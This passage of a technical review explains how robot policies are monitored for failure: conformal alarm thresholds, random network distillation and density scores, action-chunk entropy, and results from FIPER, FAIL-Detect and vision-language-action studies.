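The simplest choice is a constant threshold taken from the ranked maxima. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets one for each task at the 90th percentile. A constant threshold doesn't account for the way scores drift during successful rollouts. Römer and colleagues observe that scores vary considerably and are often lowest at the start. A likely reason is that all attempts begin in nearly the same scene, which the nominal data cover well, and then diverge as the robot moves objects. Adding up recent scores also lowers the early values, because the first step has only one score to add.

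Suppose that successful rollouts score about 1.0 ± 0.1 at the start and 5 ± 1 near the end. A constant threshold has to be about 7 to avoid false alarms near the end. A score of 3 at the start would then not trigger the alarm, even though it is 20 standard deviations above normal.

A *pointwise* threshold instead treats each step separately. Römer and colleagues calculate it as

$$\eta_t = \mu(t) + z_{1-\delta}\,\sigma(t)$$

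where $\mu(t)$ and $\sigma(t)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the successful scores at step $t$, and $z_{1-\delta}$ is the corresponding quantile of the normal distribution, 1.64 for a 5% rate. (Their main text describes it as a percentile of the scores at each step, and their appendix gives this formula.) The pointwise threshold is sensitive throughout the rollout and exists for any number of rollouts above one. But it assumes normally distributed scores, which is doubtful for errors that cannot fall below zero, and it limits false alarms only at each step. Attempts at their rope-folding task last 55 steps on average. With a 5% chance at each step, independent steps would produce a false alarm in 94% of successes. Correlation between steps lowers this figure, but no formula gives the result.

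The *functional band* of Diquigiovanni and colleagues also varies over time but limits false alarms over the whole rollout. It works as follows:

1. Split the calibration rollouts into two groups.
2. Average the scores of the first group at each step to get the curve $\mu(t)$, and choose a *modulation function* $c(t)$ that sets the relative width of the band.
3. For each rollout $j$ in the second group, find its largest deviation from the curve,
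$$R_j = \max_t \frac{|s^{(j)}_t - \mu(t)|}{c(t)}$$
4. Rank these deviations, select one with the same formula as before, call it $r$, and set $\eta_t = \mu(t) + r\,c(t)$.

Taking the maximum over time in the third step makes the limit apply to the whole rollout. If $c(t)$ is constant, the band has the same width throughout, so in the example a width of 2 gives a threshold of 3 at the start and 7 at the end. If $c(t)$ follows the spread of the scores, the threshold drops to about 1.2 at the start and stays at 7 at the end.

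Xu and colleagues use both versions. Their adaptive $c(t)$ is the largest deviation at each step in the first group, after they exclude the most extreme rollouts. They drop the absolute value because an alarm needs only an upper limit. As printed, their formula subtracts the score from the mean, which measures how far the score falls below the mean. An upper threshold requires subtracting the mean from the score.

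A band needs more rollouts than a constant threshold because only the second group is ranked. Splitting 50 rollouts evenly leaves 25 to rank, enough for a 5% false-alarm rate if the largest deviation sets the threshold. Splitting 10 leaves 5, and the lowest attainable rate is then 16.7%. Xu and colleagues aimed for 5% on their real robots but ranked only 12 to 23 rollouts, fewer than the required 19 in five of the eight settings. They found that changing the permitted rate had little effect on these robots and attributed this to the small number of rollouts. At every rate below the lowest attainable one, the largest deviation sets the threshold, so changing the rate within that range leaves the threshold the same.

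Both time-varying thresholds also assume that all rollouts reach the same stage of the task at the same step. If a robot hesitates for three seconds before grasping a cup, its scores during the grasp are compared with scores from robots already carrying one. Römer and colleagues found that such thresholds cause more false alarms when the order or timing of subtasks varies. Successful rollouts also differ in length, so the last part of the mean curve comes only from the slowest ones.

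### A score is too low on its own training data

Training lowers reconstruction error and distillation error most on the training rollouts, so a new successful rollout, even an ordinary one, usually scores higher than they do. In the extreme case of infinite-width theory, a threshold set from scores on the training inputs would be zero, and any new success would trigger the alarm.

Split conformal prediction avoids this by fitting the score on one set of rollouts and ranking the scores of a separate calibration set. The fitted score then treats calibration and new rollouts alike. Hennhöfer and colleagues stress that the guarantee depends on this split.

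Römer and colleagues use the same rollouts to train the predictor network and to calibrate the threshold. They acknowledge that their guarantee strictly requires separate sets, but report that reusing one set worked well in their experiments. The predictor has more than 21 million weights and is trained for 250 epochs. For the chair-pushing task, the data come from 10 rollouts averaging eight policy steps each, or about 80 observation embeddings, which a network of this size could fit very closely. The false alarm rate exceeded the permitted level. They attribute this to test conditions that differed from the calibration data, and suspect that separate sets and more calibration rollouts would help.

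In this invented example, an engineer trains a predictor on ten successful rollouts, whose highest distillation errors are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 1.9. Errors on new successes are 50% higher, so ten new successes have maxima of 1.5, 1.65, 1.8 and so on up to 2.85. A threshold at the highest training value, 1.9, should flag one new success in eleven, but it flags seven of these ten.

The low threshold also catches more failures. A failed rollout with a maximum score of 2.6 triggers the alarm at 1.9 but not at 2.85, the highest value among the new successes. Reusing the training rollouts therefore raises the true positive rate and lowers the true negative rate, so balanced accuracy may hardly change. A good balanced accuracy does not show that the false-alarm rate is as low as promised.

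Richter and Roy took the same shortcut, as did Amini and colleagues, so false alarms on new but familiar images were probably more common than their percentiles imply. The shortcut may also have contributed to RND-DAgger's needless interruptions in Tang and Zhi's test. Xu and colleagues train their scores on demonstrations and calibrate them on separate successful rollouts of the policy, which avoids the problem.

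When successful rollouts are scarce, setting some aside for calibration leaves even fewer for training. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, propose training several scoring models, each without some of the data. With ten rollouts, an engineer could train ten predictors, each on nine rollouts, and use each predictor to score the rollout it was not trained on. All ten rollouts then contribute a held-out maximum score, so the lowest attainable false-alarm rate is 1/11, compared with 1/6 for an even split into training and calibration data.

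The exact guarantee no longer holds because the ten predictors share most of their training data. Hennhöfer and Preisach call the resulting p-values heuristic approximations. Their preferred variant evaluates each new input with all ten predictors, so RND loses part of its speed advantage over an ensemble. A faster variant trains one final predictor on all the data and assumes that it behaves much like the other ten. For RND, the predictors should share one target network and one set of starting weights, since different random targets would add variation.

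### Single steps, windows and running totals

A score can also be aggregated over time before it meets the threshold. Let

$$A_t = \sum_{j=0}^{w-1} s(x_{t-j})$$

be the sum of the last $w$ scores, or of all scores so far if there are fewer. With $w = 1$ the alarm uses only the current step, as Xu and colleagues' does. Römer and colleagues use a sliding window and try lengths from 1 to 50 steps. If $w$ is at least as long as the rollout, $A_t$ is a running total, which *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* uses for a score that measures how consistent successive action chunks are.

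Suppose the score is normally 1. A hand passing in front of the camera raises it to 10 for one step, while a dropped object raises it to 4 and keeps it there. A single-step threshold high enough to avoid an alarm for the hand would also miss the dropped object. Summing the scores over the last five steps gives at most 14 for the hand and up to 20 for the dropped object, so a threshold of 15 separates them. The alarm sounds at the fourth step after the drop, when the sum reaches 17. This delay matters more for a robot near people than for one sorting parcels.

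A running total can reveal a score that is slightly too high throughout an attempt, such as one caused by jittery movement. It is also easy to calibrate, because if the score is never negative, the total never falls and its maximum is its final value. But the total also grows with time. If every step scores 1 and the longest successful calibration rollout takes 60 steps, a threshold of 60 flags any attempt still running at step 61. Failed attempts often continue until the time limit, so the alarm catches many of them only because they are long, and it also flags slow successes.

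*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) smooths scores over a 50-step window that gives the most recent scores the most weight. It then takes the maximum smoothed score from each rollout, because a threshold calibrated on raw scores would not keep its false-alarm rate when applied to smoothed ones.

Some earlier work on autonomous vehicles calibrated individual images instead of whole rollouts. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) did this with a variational autoencoder's reconstructions. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (2020) warns that an alarm based on one image's p-value would be oversensitive. *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) therefore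 combines the p-values of the last 20 images into a quantity called a *martingale*:

$$M_t = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=t-19}^{t} \varepsilon\, p_i^{\varepsilon - 1} \, d\varepsilon$$

For familiar images the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each factor averages 1. Consistently small p-values make the product grow rapidly. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, twenty p-values of 0.05 give a product of about 9.8 million, while one p-value of 0.05 among nineteen of 0.5 gives 0.003. The window is short because images in a sequence are exchangeable only over a brief stretch, whose length depends on the vehicle's speed. Even within 20 images, neighboring frames are nearly identical, so one odd view can count many times. Calibrating on whole rollouts avoids this problem because correlation within a rollout does not affect the ranking of the maxima.

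### What the guarantee covers

With a constant threshold or a functional band, separate training and calibration rollouts and the corrected rank, the guarantee reads

$$P(\text{alarm at any step} \mid \text{new successful rollout}) \le \delta$$

The new rollout has to come from the same distribution as the calibration rollouts, and the probability is an average over possible calibration sets.

The guarantee does not cover how many failures the alarm catches. A score that returned random numbers regardless of what the robot did would satisfy it, but would detect failures no better than chance. The detection rate depends on the quality of the score, and measuring that rate requires a test on actual failures.

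The guarantee also doesn't cover benign novelty. If the robot succeeds with a tablecloth that appeared in none of the calibration rollouts, that success comes from a different distribution, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 100%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* points out that no method can guarantee it won't raise false alarms in such cases without failure data or assumptions about the new conditions. In Xu and colleagues' real-robot tests, bands calibrated only in familiar conditions flagged most successes in some unfamiliar ones. Collecting successful rollouts in the new conditions and recalibrating restores the guarantee there, but someone must know in advance what those conditions will be.

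For robots that follow written instructions, the new condition may be an entire task. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) sets the threshold using tasks the robot has practiced and applies it to others. It reports that successful rollouts have similar scores on both, which is encouraging, but the mathematics does not guarantee this for other tasks. Gradual changes can also undermine the guarantee. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior as reasons it does not strictly hold after deployment.

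Using two alarms can also change the limit on false alarms. If each has a 5% limit and the robot stops only when both sound, the limit is still 5%, whether or not the scores are independent. If it stops when either sounds, the limit rises to 10%.

Even when the guarantee holds, most alarms can be false. Suppose a policy fails in 2 of 100 attempts, and the alarm catches both failures but also sounds in 5% of the 98 successes. That gives about five false alarms and two real ones, so 71% of the alarms interrupt a robot that would have succeeded. Some statistical procedures limit this share directly, but the standard one needs a batch of p-values at once, and Hennhöfer and colleagues note that the versions for decisions made one at a time are more conservative.

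## Predicting failures of diffusion and flow-matching policies

The number of failures a calibrated alarm catches depends on the score and its input. RND can only measure novelty in the inputs to its two networks. For policies that generate action chunks by diffusion or flow matching, researchers have tried three inputs: the planned actions alone, the observation and actions together, and the observation embedding alone.

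### Actions, observations or both

Researchers first used RND with diffusion models to choose among plans. *ReDiffuser* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) samples an agent's decisions from a diffusion model in offline reinforcement learning. Because the sampling is random, some decisions are worse than others, so *ReDiffuser* uses RND to estimate how reliable each one is and adapts how far ahead the agent plans based on that estimate. *Curiosity-Diffuser* (2025) uses RND during sampling to steer the diffusion model toward familiar trajectories.

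Choosing among samples requires only a ranking, so the agent takes the most familiar of ten candidates even if all ten are bad. An alarm has to detect that all ten are bad, which also depends on how large the errors are.

Römer and colleagues turned ReDiffuser's method into an alarm, RND-A, to compare with their own. Its networks score the action chunk the policy has just generated. This score may miss an unfamiliar scene, because the policy was trained to generate chunks that look like the demonstrated ones and may do so there too. For example, if someone removes the towel from the table, the robot may still reach for the usual spot with an ordinary movement.

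Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *PATCH*, saw this weakness on two real arms, one folding a towel and the other placing a cup on a rack. Their 400 short test recordings were split equally among normal attempts, clutter away from the arm's path, a hand or towel that briefly entered the workspace, and an obstacle that stayed in the path. Only the last of these should trigger an alarm. Their version of RND-A raised few false alarms but missed many of the lasting obstacles. They suggest that an action-based score can stay steady while an obstacle enters the arm's path.

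In FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues combine a score with a time-varying conformal band. RND is one of the scores they tried, and its networks receive both the action and the observation, which is the policy's embedding of the last two time steps. Using both inputs can reveal an ordinary movement in the wrong situation, such as a reach for the towel when the gripper should be folding it. But a high score does not show whether the scene, the movement or the combination was unusual. The observation is also larger than the action chunk, with 274 numbers against 160 in one simulated task and 4,176 against 320 in their towel-folding task.

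Römer and colleagues' score, RND-OE, takes only the observation embedding as input, so it cannot flag a badly sampled movement in a familiar scene until the movement has changed what the robot observes. In their tests, embeddings worked significantly better than raw camera images. The encoder has already removed many irrelevant details, so the predictor has less to learn from a few rollouts.

| | RND in FAIL-Detect | RND-OE | RND-A |
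|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Observation features and planned chunk | Observation embedding | Planned chunk |
| Training data | The policy's demonstrations | 10 or 50 successful rollouts | 10 or 50 successful rollouts |
| Threshold in the main results | Functional band | Constant | Constant |

The predictor's training data affect what it scores as familiar. A policy moves a little differently from its demonstrators, so a predictor trained on demonstrations may give even the policy's successes slightly raised novelty scores. Training the predictor on the policy's own successes avoids this and also works when the demonstrations are unavailable, as with a downloaded policy, but the dataset is much smaller.

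The networks also differ. In simulation, Xu and colleagues gave RND the same architecture as the policy network at a quarter of its size, with the action chunk as the main input and the observation as context. On real robots, they used the policy's full size because this improved performance. Römer and colleagues used plain fully connected networks. Their target has four layers, with widths of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 before the output. The predictor has the same first three layers and then narrows through 2,048 and 1,024, for six layers in all. They made the predictor slightly larger so it could match the target closely on the nominal data.

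### FAIL-Detect in simulation and on real arms

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four simulated tasks: putting a can in a bin, fitting a square nut over a rod, passing a hammer from one arm to another, and assembling a frame with a tool hanging on it. To create unfamiliar conditions, they raised one camera by 10 cm during the attempt, as if someone had bumped it. The flow-matching policy's success rate fell from 98% to 84% on the can task, from 85% to 63% on the hammer task and from 77% to 53% on the frame task. They calibrated the scores on 747 to 989 successful rollouts per task, then tested each score on 1,000 rollouts per task in familiar conditions and 2,000 with the raised camera.

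The evaluation compared nine scores on four tasks under two conditions, using both balanced and weighted accuracy, which makes 16 comparisons. RND was among the three best scores in 10 of them and the best in 2. If all nine scores were equally good, each would reach the top three about five times by chance. logpZO reached the top three in 11 comparisons and was the best in 9 or 10 (the figure caption and the main text give different counts). STAC, the score by Agia and colleagues that measures how consistent successive action chunks are, reached the top three in 9 and was the best in 4. PCA-kmeans, which measures the distance from an observation to the nearest of 64 cluster centers in the training data, reached the top three in only 3.

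These counts don't show by how much one score beat another. Xu and colleagues also report that the best score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots. An engineer would do worse in practice, because they could not know in advance which score would be best for their task.

In the real-robot tests, two arms folded a red towel or cleaned up a spill. RND was in the top three in 8 of 12 comparisons and the best in none, while logpZO was in the top three in 9 and the best in 7. PCA-kmeans did much better here than in simulation, and was in the top three in 7 comparisons and the best in one. The team left out STAC because it samples 256 action chunks at every step. In simulation, STAC took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO.

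The hardware rankings are based on few failures. For example, when a flow-matching policy wiped up a spill with an unfamiliar green towel, two of the 20 test rollouts failed. Missing one of these failures lowers the true positive rate by 0.5 and the balanced accuracy by 0.25, which could easily change the ranking of the eight scores.

### The density score that RND competes with

The logpZO score comes from flow matching applied to observations instead of actions. Xu and colleagues draw a random noise vector $Z$ for each nominal observation $O$ and train a network $f$ to predict the direction from one to the other at every point on the straight line between them:

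$$f\bigl(O + s(Z - O),\, s\bigr) \approx Z - O, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

Xu and colleagues use the network to estimate where the flow would carry a new observation. A familiar observation should end up at a vector that looks like Gaussian noise, and an unfamiliar one should end up further from the origin. The score is the squared length of the resulting vector. Computing the exact density would also require the term for how much the flow stretches or squeezes space, as in the normalizing flow for the walking robot. They leave this term out because it is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Their version that includes it, lopO, was less successful.

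Their main text describes following the flow over the whole path from $s = 0$ to $s = 1$, but their appendix gives a single step:

$$\text{score}(O) = \lVert O + f(O, 0) \rVert^2$$

With a single step, the score is a kind of reconstruction error. At $s = 0$ the network receives only $O$, which contains no information about the random $Z$. The best prediction of $Z - O$ is therefore its average, which is $-O$ because $Z$ averages zero. The score is the squared difference between the network's output and $-O$, so it measures how well the network copies its input with the sign reversed. A perfectly trained network would return $-O$ for every familiar observation, and the score would be zero. The network has no bottleneck, so only the limits of what it learned keep it from copying unfamiliar inputs equally well.

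Following the whole path gives a different score. A perfect flow would turn familiar observations into standard Gaussian vectors, whose average squared length equals the number of dimensions, which is 274 in one simulated task. Römer and colleagues describe their reimplementation of logpZO as solving for the whole path, so the two studies may have tested different scores under the same name.

### Gripper readings and images

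Xu and colleagues saw logpZO jump when the square nut slipped from the gripper, when the hammer fell between the two arms, and when a towel fold failed. They list as a limitation that the learned scores sometimes followed simple robot state, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, more closely than the visual features.

Gripper readings could explain some of the successful alarms. A gripper that loses a nut closes further than it does around a nut, and the demonstrations contain no such reading at that point in the task. The change is large, has little noise and can be detected without images. An RND predictor can learn the usual gripper readings quickly, whereas thousands of image features vary even during successful attempts, which can hide a small visual change.

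A score that depends on the gripper reading would work well for dropped objects but poorly for many other failures. A robot can fold a towel crookedly, or put a cup down ten centimeters from the rack, while its gripper opens and closes exactly as in the demonstrations. Training the score once without the gripper reading and once without the images would show how much each contributes. Without this test on a given task, a good detection rate on dropped objects is weak evidence that the score would detect misplaced ones.

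RND-OE may have the same problem, since its embedding also includes the robot's state. Xu and colleagues suggest looking for network designs that make better use of the images.

### FIPER on five tasks

Römer and colleagues' method, FIPER, combines RND-OE with a measure of how uncertain the policy's actions are. They tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones. In simulation, one robot arm sorted two blocks into boxes of matching colors, another placed a block on a target area (the first stage of a stacking task), and a simple pusher moved a flat T-shaped block onto a marked area (the Push-T benchmark). In the real tasks, an arm folded a rope into a pretzel shape and a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table. Flow-matching policies controlled the sorting and stacking tasks, and diffusion policies controlled the other three.

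To cause more failures, the researchers changed the blocks' sizes, the target positions, the shape of the T, and the starting positions of the rope and chair. They also rotated the rope about its own axis, which changes how it bends. The rope looks normal on camera until the robot lays one end down and it springs back, so an alarm can only respond several steps into the attempt.

The table gives each method's balanced accuracy on each task, averaged over five training runs and the ten permitted false-alarm rates.

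| Task | Test rollouts | RND-A | RND-OE | logpZO | Action entropy | RND-OE and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 400 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking | 800 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Push-T | 300 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Pretzel | 20 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Chair | 20 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
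| Average detection time | | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

RND-OE is about as accurate as logpZO on average, and it raises its correct alarms earlier, after 18% of the maximum rollout length compared with 35% for logpZO. It also flagged more of the failures (89% versus 55%), but it raised false alarms on 55% of successes, compared with 16% for logpZO.

RND-OE was also the least consistent method across training runs. On the chair task, its balanced accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.14 across the five runs, compared with 0.02 for logpZO. The random initialization of the target network and the task's tiny training set may both contribute.

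### Push-T, where novelty says little about failure

On Push-T, RND-OE had a balanced accuracy of 0.55, barely better than chance. It flagged 80% of failures and 69% of successes. Its correct alarms came on average after 2% of the maximum rollout length of 38 policy steps, which is less than one step. Most of them must therefore have sounded on the first image, before the robot had moved.

An alarm on the first image can depend only on how the scene looks at the start, which hardly predicts the outcome on this task. The policy succeeded in 40% of 150 attempts with the familiar T and 29% of 150 attempts with an altered one. A perfect novelty detector would flag every attempt with an altered T and no others. It would therefore flag about 106 of 196 failures (54%) and leave 60 of about 104 successes (58%) unflagged. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.56, almost the same as RND-OE's.

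RND-OE made different errors from this hypothetical detector. It flagged about 71 successes, but only about 44 successes involved an altered T, so it must also have flagged at least 27 of the 60 successes with the familiar T. A likely reason is that the T can start in many positions and angles, and 50 successful rollouts cover only some of them. The threshold was probably also too low, since it came from the same rollouts that trained the predictor.

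The same calculation can be made for the two block tasks. On sorting, a perfect detector of altered scenes would have a balanced accuracy of 0.63, and RND-OE had 0.59. On stacking, the perfect detector would have 0.59, but RND-OE had 0.70. The extra accuracy on stacking has to come from events during the attempt. Stacking failures often happen because the robot fails to grasp a block, which changes both the image and the robot's state.

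Better novelty detection would not help much on Push-T, because the policy failed more than half the time even with the familiar T. To predict those failures, an alarm needs some information about what the policy will do.

### Measuring uncertainty in the action chunk

Römer and colleagues get this information from *action-chunk entropy* (ACE). At each policy step, the software samples a batch of action chunks for the same observation, 30 to 256 depending on the task, and converts them into positions of the robot's hand. It treats each future step in the chunk separately. It divides space into cells, counts the share $p_c$ of the sampled positions in each cell $c$, and adds up the entropies over the $H$ steps of the chunk:

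$$s_{\text{ACE}} = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \Bigl( -\sum_c p_c^{(i)} \log_2 p_c^{(i)} \Bigr)$$

Suppose the policy samples 32 chunks, and at some future step half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. If each group fits in one cell, the entropy at that step is 1 bit. If the 32 positions land in 32 different cells, the entropy is 5 bits. Variance could rank these two cases in the opposite order, because two tight groups 20 cm apart have a standard deviation of 10 cm, while 32 positions scattered over a few centimeters have a much smaller one. Entropy is therefore low for a policy that has learned two good ways around the obstacle and high for one whose sampled grasp positions are scattered.

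STAC has trouble with the same situation because it compares the action distributions from consecutive steps. When the policy commits to the left or the right, the distribution changes sharply even though nothing has gone wrong. In Römer and colleagues' tests, STAC detected 9% of failures on sorting, 35% on stacking and 49% on Push-T, while entropy detected 76% to 99%.

Entropy is also a weaker signal when the demonstrations varied a lot, because the sampled actions then spread out even in successful attempts, which raises the threshold. The method needs a policy that gives different actions for the same observation. In *Rewind-IL*, Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026) could not apply it to their main policy, which returns a single chunk, so they tested only the RND part of FIPER.

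### Requiring both signals

FIPER raises an alarm only if the RND score and the entropy exceed their thresholds at the same step. A green towel that the robot handles well may raise the RND score, but it triggers no alarm because the sampled actions still agree. Where demonstrators acted in several ways, the entropy may rise, but the RND score should stay low because the scene is familiar. Both scores should be high when the towel has slipped and the policy has not learned where to reach next. FIPER would miss a failure in which the sampled actions agree but are wrong, even if the scene is clearly unfamiliar.

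For each of the three threshold types, Römer and colleagues compared this rule with one that raises an alarm when either score is too high.

| Alarm sounds when | Threshold | Failures flagged | Successes left alone | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are high | Pointwise | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Both are high | Functional band | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
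| Both are high | Constant | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Either is high | Pointwise | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Either is high | Functional band | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Either is high | Constant | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

With the pointwise threshold, requiring both signals raises the share of successes that are not flagged from 5% to 65% and lowers the share of failures caught from 100% to 91%. Römer and colleagues conclude that most failures combine unfamiliar observations with uncertain actions. They recommend using the either-score rule with a constant threshold when a missed failure could hurt someone.

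The two thresholds with a balanced accuracy of 0.78 suit different uses. The pointwise one warns earlier but interrupts about a third of successful attempts and has no guarantee for whole rollouts. The functional band interrupts 16% of them, still more than the permitted 1% to 10%, and warns when almost half of the maximum time has passed. The researchers describe the thresholds with a guarantee as better suited to detecting failures than to predicting them. They also say an accuracy of 78% may be too low for an assembly line, where false alarms are costly.

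RND-OE contributes less to the combination than the averages suggest. Adding it to entropy raised average balanced accuracy from 0.74 to 0.78, but almost all of that gain came from the two real tasks, pretzel (0.03) and chair (0.16). The gain was 0.01 on sorting and zero on stacking and Push-T. The real tasks have 20 test rollouts each, while the three simulated tasks have 1,500 between them. About two-thirds of the chair rollouts succeeded, so one more false alarm on that task would lower its balanced accuracy by about 0.04.

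### Windows and the choice of settings

When Römer and colleagues shortened their sliding window to a single step and used the pointwise threshold, the alarm flagged most successful attempts and was only slightly faster. Longer windows generally improved accuracy but delayed the alarm. Using a running total over the whole attempt made STAC more accurate but much slower, and Römer and colleagues concluded that it mostly detects failures by their length.

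The RND score that they add up is the distance between the two networks' outputs, not its square. Squaring would make no difference to an alarm based on a single step, but it matters when scores are summed over a window. In the earlier example of a hand passing the camera (10 for one step) and a dropped object (4 at every step), a threshold could separate the five-step sums of 14 and 20. With squared scores, the sums are 104 for the hand and 80 for the dropped object, so no threshold can flag the dropped object without also flagging the hand.

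The best window length depended heavily on the method. Römer and colleagues tried lengths from 1 to 50 with each threshold type and kept the setting with the highest timestep-wise accuracy across all tasks. For RND-OE this was a single step with a constant threshold, for logpZO 15 steps, and for entropy 45 steps with a pointwise threshold. FIPER used windows of 25 and 50 steps. In the chair task no attempt lasts more than 22 steps, so both windows amount to running totals. Attempt length alone doesn't explain FIPER's result there, since its correct alarms came after about six steps on average, before a typical attempt had ended.

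The windows and thresholds were selected using the outcomes of the test rollouts, including the failures. No score was trained on failures, but with 150 combinations of window and threshold per score, the selected one may do well on these rollouts partly by chance, and FIPER has two windows to choose. An engineer without failures to test on could not select settings this way, so the reported accuracies are probably somewhat too high for every method.

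The permitted false-alarm rate mattered less. A stricter rate reduced both false alarms and detections, and these effects largely canceled out in balanced and timestep-wise accuracy, so Römer and colleagues averaged over ten rates instead of choosing one.

### What carries over between the studies

RND and logpZO are about equally accurate in both studies, with logpZO slightly ahead. This holds for different RND inputs, for training on demonstrations or rollouts, and for calibration sets of 10 to almost 1,000 rollouts. PCA-kmeans is less accurate on average in both studies, although it was the best method on Römer and colleagues' stacking task.

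The two studies differ on which score detects failures faster. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, logpZO was among the three fastest scores in 7 of 8 settings and RND in 3. In Römer and colleagues' tests, RND-OE was about twice as fast as logpZO. Differences in thresholds and windows could account for much of this. Xu and colleagues used single steps and the same type of threshold band for both scores, while Römer and colleagues used a single step for RND-OE and summed logpZO over 15 steps, which delays an alarm.

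Neither study varies the input while keeping the networks, training data and threshold the same. The closest comparison is between RND-OE and RND-A, which Römer and colleagues trained on the same rollouts. RND-OE did better on average because of the stacking and pretzel tasks, but RND-A did slightly better on the sorting and chair tasks. This is weak evidence that observations are a better input than actions, though Zhou and colleagues' test with obstacles also favors observations.

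Zheng and colleagues compared RND on encoder embeddings with a FAIL-Detect monitor that used an RND score, on six real two-arm tasks. Both had an average balanced accuracy of 0.80 with a flow-matching policy, and 0.75 and 0.78 respectively with a policy that returns a single chunk. So adding a time-varying band and changing the input made little difference on average. Their own score, which measures how much each new chunk differs from the plan made one step earlier, reached 0.95 with both policies. They set the permitted false-alarm rate to 0.1% for all methods. This rate suited their score, which had a balanced accuracy of only 0.51 at 5%.

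The averages do not show how much results differ between policies. When the robot had to put a pencil in a notebook and close the cover, RND on embeddings raised no alarm in 93% of successful runs with the flow-matching policy, but in only 7% with the other policy. Both policies had the same encoder design, and RND caught every failure with both. Test results for the monitor on one policy may therefore not apply to a replacement policy, even for the same task.

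## Results on vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on large collections of images and text. Its developers attach an *action expert*, a smaller network that generates movements, usually by flow matching, and train the combination on recordings of many robots doing many tasks. The user can command the robot in words, for example "put the bowl on the plate". Laboratories often fine-tune the model on their own robot, with perhaps 100 demonstrations per task. The models are large, with 0.9 billion weights in X-VLA and 3.6 billion in π0.5, the successor to π0.

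Pretraining helps these models succeed in scenes that were not in the fine-tuning demonstrations. On one group of simulated household tasks, π0.5 still succeeded in 98% of attempts after researchers changed the colors, textures or sizes of the objects. An RND predictor trains only on the fine-tuning data or on a few successful rollouts, so its error can be high in a scene that the policy handles because of pretraining. Benign novelty should therefore be more common with VLAs than with policies trained from scratch on one task.

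*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, which shares its lead author with the FIPER paper that proposed RND-OE, similarly describes a shift in the observations as "not, by itself, a reliable indicator of impending failure" for such policies.

### Fitting many tokens into one input

A VLA splits each camera image into patches and each instruction into pieces of words, and it represents each patch or piece as a vector called a *token*. One observation therefore becomes a long list of tokens that grows with the length of the instruction. RND's networks need an input of fixed size, which three studies from June 2026 provide in different ways.

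*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* takes the keys and values from a middle layer of the vision-language model, which are vectors stored for each token that the action expert reads. The researchers join them into one vector and pad shorter instructions with zeros to the length of the longest, so that one detector can cover all the tasks. The resulting vector is very long. For example, 200 tokens with 600 stored numbers each would give 120,000 entries, while the study's small Push-T policy supplies only 66.

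Padding solves the problem of size, but it may cause false alarms when a user rewords a short command at greater length. The new tokens fill positions that were zero in every demonstration of that task, so the score could rise even though the command's meaning has not changed. The study did not test this because its policy succeeded in only 6% of attempts with altered instructions, too few successes to measure false alarms.

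In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) use the last layer of the action expert, which has one token for each future action in the chunk. They average these tokens to get a vector of the same size for any instruction. Averaging can hide a single odd action. If one token in ten shifts by 1 and the others do not move, the average shifts by only 0.1.

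*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of last-layer tokens but scores each one separately. One predictor and one target process every token, and the novelty score is the mean error across tokens. An unusual token therefore contributes a tenth of its own error to the score. If the error grows with the square of the shift, this is more than the token would contribute if the tokens were averaged before scoring.

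Last-layer tokens also depend on the random noise from which a flow-matching policy builds its actions, so they can change while the scene stays the same. Seligmann and colleagues remove this variation by running the network one extra time at the start of the flow, always with the same noise sample. With π0.5, RND's average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.73 with the fixed noise and 0.49 with features computed from random noise at all stages of the flow. This area summarizes how well a score separates failures from successes over all thresholds. A score that carries no information gets an area equal to the share of rollouts that fail, which averaged about 0.43 on their tasks, so RND on the noisy features was hardly better than chance.

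### Comparing RND with a second copy of the policy

The main competitor in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* is *velocity-field disagreement*, a deep ensemble with only two members. The researchers fine-tune the policy twice from the same pretrained model. While one copy turns noise into an action chunk, the other computes the velocity it would have used at the same points. With $v^{(1)}$ and $v^{(2)}$ for the two velocity fields, $o$ for the observation and $x_s$ for the half-finished chunk at flow time $s$, the score approximates

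$$\int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\; \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert v^{(1)}(x_s, o) - v^{(2)}(x_s, o) \bigr\rVert^2 \, ds$$

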